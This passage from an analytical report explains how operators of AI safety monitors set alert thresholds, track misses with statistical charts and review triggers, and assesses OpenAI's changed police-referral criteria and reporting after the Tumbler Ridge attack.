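The imaginary monitor shows how an operator with few serious cases may have to flag many more cases to be cautious. Of the monitor's 100 serious cases, 93 score 0.04% or more, so a threshold of 0.04% would miss 7%, comfortably below the cap, and flag 30,000 cases instead of 5,075. But an operator with only 22 serious cases could certify that threshold only if all 22 scored at least 0.04%, which has about a 20% chance of happening. Otherwise the lowest score among them would be 0.01%, and a threshold there would flag everybody. With 500 serious cases, the operator would have a better than 80% chance of certifying the 0.04% threshold, but it would have to follow up about 500,000 cases to find them.

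These guarantees also hold only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If people start phrasing threats differently, the operator needs fresh cases to reset it. Changing the threshold also can't add information that is missing from the scores. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a language model's maths answers in two ways, while allowing false alarms on about 30% of correct answers. Using a separate model trained to check each step, they caught more than 90% of the wrong answers. Using the language model's own word probabilities, they caught about half.

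### Watching for the next fault

A change that passed its tests can stop working later, so the operator has to keep counting misses. The right way to count them depends on how common they are.

When misses are rare, monthly totals are mostly zeros and ones, so plotting the time between misses is more informative. Suppose a hospital expects one miss every 90 days. A gap of five days or less will follow about one miss in 19 by chance, so one short gap is no reason for alarm. Three more misses within 60 days of a miss would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The chance of going 400 days without a miss is about 1%, so a gap that long also deserves attention: either the monitor has improved or people have stopped reporting misses. If the number of patients changes, the hospital should plot the number of cases between misses instead of days.

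Where misses are common, a *cumulative sum* can reveal a small, lasting change. Suppose a monitor is expected to miss 20 serious cases a month, and the operator wants to know if the true rate rises to 25. Each month the operator adds that month's misses to a running sum and subtracts 22.5, halfway between the two rates. If the sum falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero. When the sum reaches 15, the operator starts a review.

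| Month | Misses | Misses minus 22.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 28 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 6 | 26 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

No month here reached 29 misses, the number that would justify an investigation by itself, but the sum still triggers a review in month 6. At a true rate of 20 misses a month, the sum would trigger a review less than once a decade on average, but if the rate rose to 25, it would trigger one after six or seven months.

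Both charts depend on outcomes, which may take months to appear, but the number of flags is available the same day. When a supplier upgraded the model behind one of MagicSchool's evaluators, the share of answers it passed for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers hadn't become worse. A sudden fall in flags would be more dangerous than a rise like this one, because nobody would complain about the missing alerts. An operator that screens 100,000 cases a month and normally flags about 170 a day should investigate if the number drops to 110.

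The operator should write down its triggers before it needs them, along with what each one starts:

- If the running sum reaches its limit, the operator tests the calibration of recent scores.
- If the daily number of flags leaves its usual range, engineers check the inputs and the model version that day.
- If a rule that is supposed to work every time fails once, the operator repairs it before relying on it again.
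- If two misses turn out to have the same confirmed cause, developers start work on a fix.
- If a supplier changes the model, the operator repeats the tests on serious cases and ordinary traffic.

Without such a list, the decision to review tends to depend on how much publicity a miss receives. A widely publicized miss should still prompt a review of that case, but it shouldn't change the threshold on its own.

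### What OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI has changed its rules for human reviewers, its automated responses and its public reporting since it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without telling the police. It has published little evidence about how well these changes work.

The most important change concerns referrals to the police. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it still looks for an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but that a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and reviewers look at patterns over time as well as the flagged messages. Looking at patterns could prevent a repeat of the error that officials made with the Southport attacker's three referrals.

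OpenAI's main evidence for the new criteria is that they would have led it to refer the Tumbler Ridge account, but any sufficiently loose rule would have done that. Another case shows why the company needs a better test. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded photos of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and staff know of no violence by him since. Criteria loose enough to catch the Tumbler Ridge attacker might well lead to a referral for him too. Referring him might be right given what he wrote, but his case shows that a frightening conversation isn't always followed by an attack.

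Mint also reports that staff discussed about ten cases at a meeting to settle the criteria. Ten cases may be enough to reveal disagreements between lawyers and investigators, but they are far too few to measure a miss rate. Even if all ten had been serious and the new criteria had caught every one, the miss rate could still be as high as 21% at 90% confidence.

O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that work with experts on the criteria had begun several months earlier, so OpenAI may have had at least some of the new rules before the attack. In her letter, she doesn't mention applying them to accounts the company had already banned. An operator that loosens its criteria should also review recent cases it decided not to refer, because the people in them may still be dangerous.

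OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have risen sharply. The company announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The Wall Street Journal reported an earlier total of about 15 to 30 a year. These figures imply that the rate is at least 27 times as high as before, though ChatGPT's growth may explain some of the rise, and the older figure comes from unnamed sources.

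OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but a looser rule produces more referrals whether or not it prevents any violence. The company did not say how many led to an arrest or involved a threat to a particular person. The Southport inquiry, which is now examining the role of technology companies, also heard the figure. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, all of the referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. HeadTopics is an aggregator, and its summary puts the Tumbler Ridge attack in the wrong month, so the inquiry's transcript would be a safer source. One of OpenAI's two linked examples was a cyberstalking case in Florida, which doesn't obviously involve credible and imminent attack planning.

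OpenAI's other example shows how serious the consequences of a referral can be. The company passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Depending on whether the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life or put an innocent man in custody.

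Police forces also have limited time. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that a YouTube executive told the same inquiry that British authorities would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removes. YouTube has an interest in not reporting it, and hate speech is a much broader category than credible threats. Two hundred referrals a quarter, possibly spread over many countries, are unlikely to overwhelm the police. But the burden could become serious if every chatbot company adopted flexible criteria and loosened them after each new attack.

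OpenAI's October post also announced automated measures. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the post doesn't define the warning signs or give the number of chats ended. These measures may stop ChatGPT from encouraging someone toward violence, but they could also cut off a novelist or a person describing intrusive thoughts. They might also make future misses more likely if a dangerous user moves to a system that nobody monitors. Adam Hadley, who runs the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport inquiry that people can run some models on their own computers without any restrictions.

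Outsiders can test some safeguards. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations on teenagers' accounts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders (CNA, *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*). OpenAI could similarly test its repeat-offender detector by banning test accounts and counting how many of their replacements the detector finds. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised to improve that detector and to reassess its automated thresholds periodically, but it gave no target for either.

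OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then one every six months. Rijo notes that it has not committed to including any particular figures. The most useful would be the share of referrals in which police found a real threat and the results of a random audit of flagged accounts that reviewers chose not to refer. OpenAI could also count the known attackers who had used ChatGPT but were not referred. The Southport inquiry has a list of more than 30 cases in which AI systems reportedly helped people involved in mass-casualty attacks. If all 30 involved ChatGPT and the new criteria would have caught every one, OpenAI could claim with 90% confidence that it misses at most about 7% of similar attackers. The list probably leaves out attackers who wrote nothing alarming to a chatbot.
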